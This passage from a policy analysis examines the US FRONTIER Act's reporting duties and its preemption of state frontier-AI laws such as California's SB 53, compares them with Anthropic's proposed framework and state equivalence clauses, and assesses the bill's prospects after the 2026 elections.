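Training notices would cover some runs that fail or change course. This matters little above 10^25 FLOP, because a single run costs millions of dollars and companies start few of them. Internal use is harder to define. A law could date its start from a concrete event, such as the first time the model can change the company's production code or the first time employees outside the research team have access to it.

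Neither federal proposal requires either notice. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of internal risks every three months, unless the company and the department agreed on a different schedule. Very large frontier developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months, would also have to hire a licensed independent verifier. Its assessments would cover internal use and appear at least every six months. For the largest companies, these assessments would address the objection that officials can't check the summaries they receive.

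Anthropic's framework would give the public more information. Its six-monthly risk reports would cover models that a company uses only internally if they are substantially riskier than its released ones. Under the framework, readers should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. Anthropic's August report arguably didn't meet that standard, because its public version left out how close the company's research speedup was to a factor of two. Six months is also a long time at the current pace. A company that builds a stronger internal model every month and a half would build four between reports.

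### How the FRONTIER Act would replace state filings

The FRONTIER Act would improve on the state laws in several ways besides its incident definition. It would let the government fine small frontier developers as well as large ones, up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer might have to publish a new transparency report when it releases the weights of an existing model, which SB 53 probably doesn't require. A company that redacted a public document would have to send the Commerce Department the full version.

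In exchange, section 9 of the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party audits or incident reports. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law came first. But the bill also bars states from *enforcing* such rules, and its sponsors intended to reach the existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets.

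The larger problem is that the bill would block state rules on more models than it regulates. Its reporting duties begin at 10^26 operations, but section 9, which blocks state rules, applies to developers of any AI model. If California responded to Anthropic's disclosure by requiring risk reports on models above 10^25, the federal law would probably block the requirement, even though no federal rule would cover those models. It could also block the expanded incident reporting that California's governor announced in November.

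Section 9 could also create a temporary gap, because it has no delayed start. Large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its incident reporting system. If courts read the clause as covering existing state laws, companies might not have to provide some records to anyone in the meantime. Adding a sentence that keeps state laws in force until the federal duties begin would fix this.

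State officials would lose some authority, but attorneys general could sue over violations and could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and internal-use summaries. States without their own AI law would gain access to these documents.

Supporters of preemption want a single set of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, contrasting its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork." Only three states have such laws, and they share most of their definitions, but a company now has to report the same incident in three places under two different deadlines.

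The June draft would have frozen state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

Anthropic's draft would also override the three state laws. This seems to conflict with its June framework, under which Congress should override state laws only if a federal law met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the wording after criticism from safety advocates. Cimino said that states should keep an important role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators.

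### Equivalence clauses

A federal law without a preemption clause could still replace some state filings through the state laws' equivalence clauses. Morrison Foerster explains that once a state designates a federal rule, a developer can opt into it by filing a declaration. After that, complying with the federal rule satisfies the state's requirement, and breaking it violates state law.

California could probably designate the FRONTIER Act's incident rules in place of its own, since they set a deadline of 72 hours rather than 15 days and define incidents more broadly in most respects. California would still require companies' transparency reports and internal-use summaries, because the clause that allows this covers only incident reporting. Illinois could also accept federal frameworks and audits.

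Equivalence clauses reduce paperwork without ending the state's authority. They may also protect the state laws in court. Judges sometimes find that a federal law displaces state rules even though Congress never said so, and Morrison Foerster thinks this is less likely to happen to a state law that already makes room for federal standards. However, these clauses don't extend coverage to models that neither government covers.

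### Prospects after the November elections

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on July 23, the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action as of early September, and the bill does not appear to have advanced since. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapse, so the sponsors would almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

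Democrats won both houses in November, so they would control the committees that consider a new version of the bill. It would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Party control may matter less for this bill than for most, since it had three sponsors from each party. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate safety bill in the Senate in September. The Senate bill's thresholds are not public.

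The states' experience suggests that a new law may not reach much wider than existing ones. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that followed existing industry practice became law. By that standard, a compute threshold of 10^25 limited to very large companies has a better chance of passing than a duty to test every capable model, especially since a leading developer has asked for it. If the FRONTIER Act is reintroduced, its sponsors could also lower the compute threshold, or at least let the Commerce Department do so.
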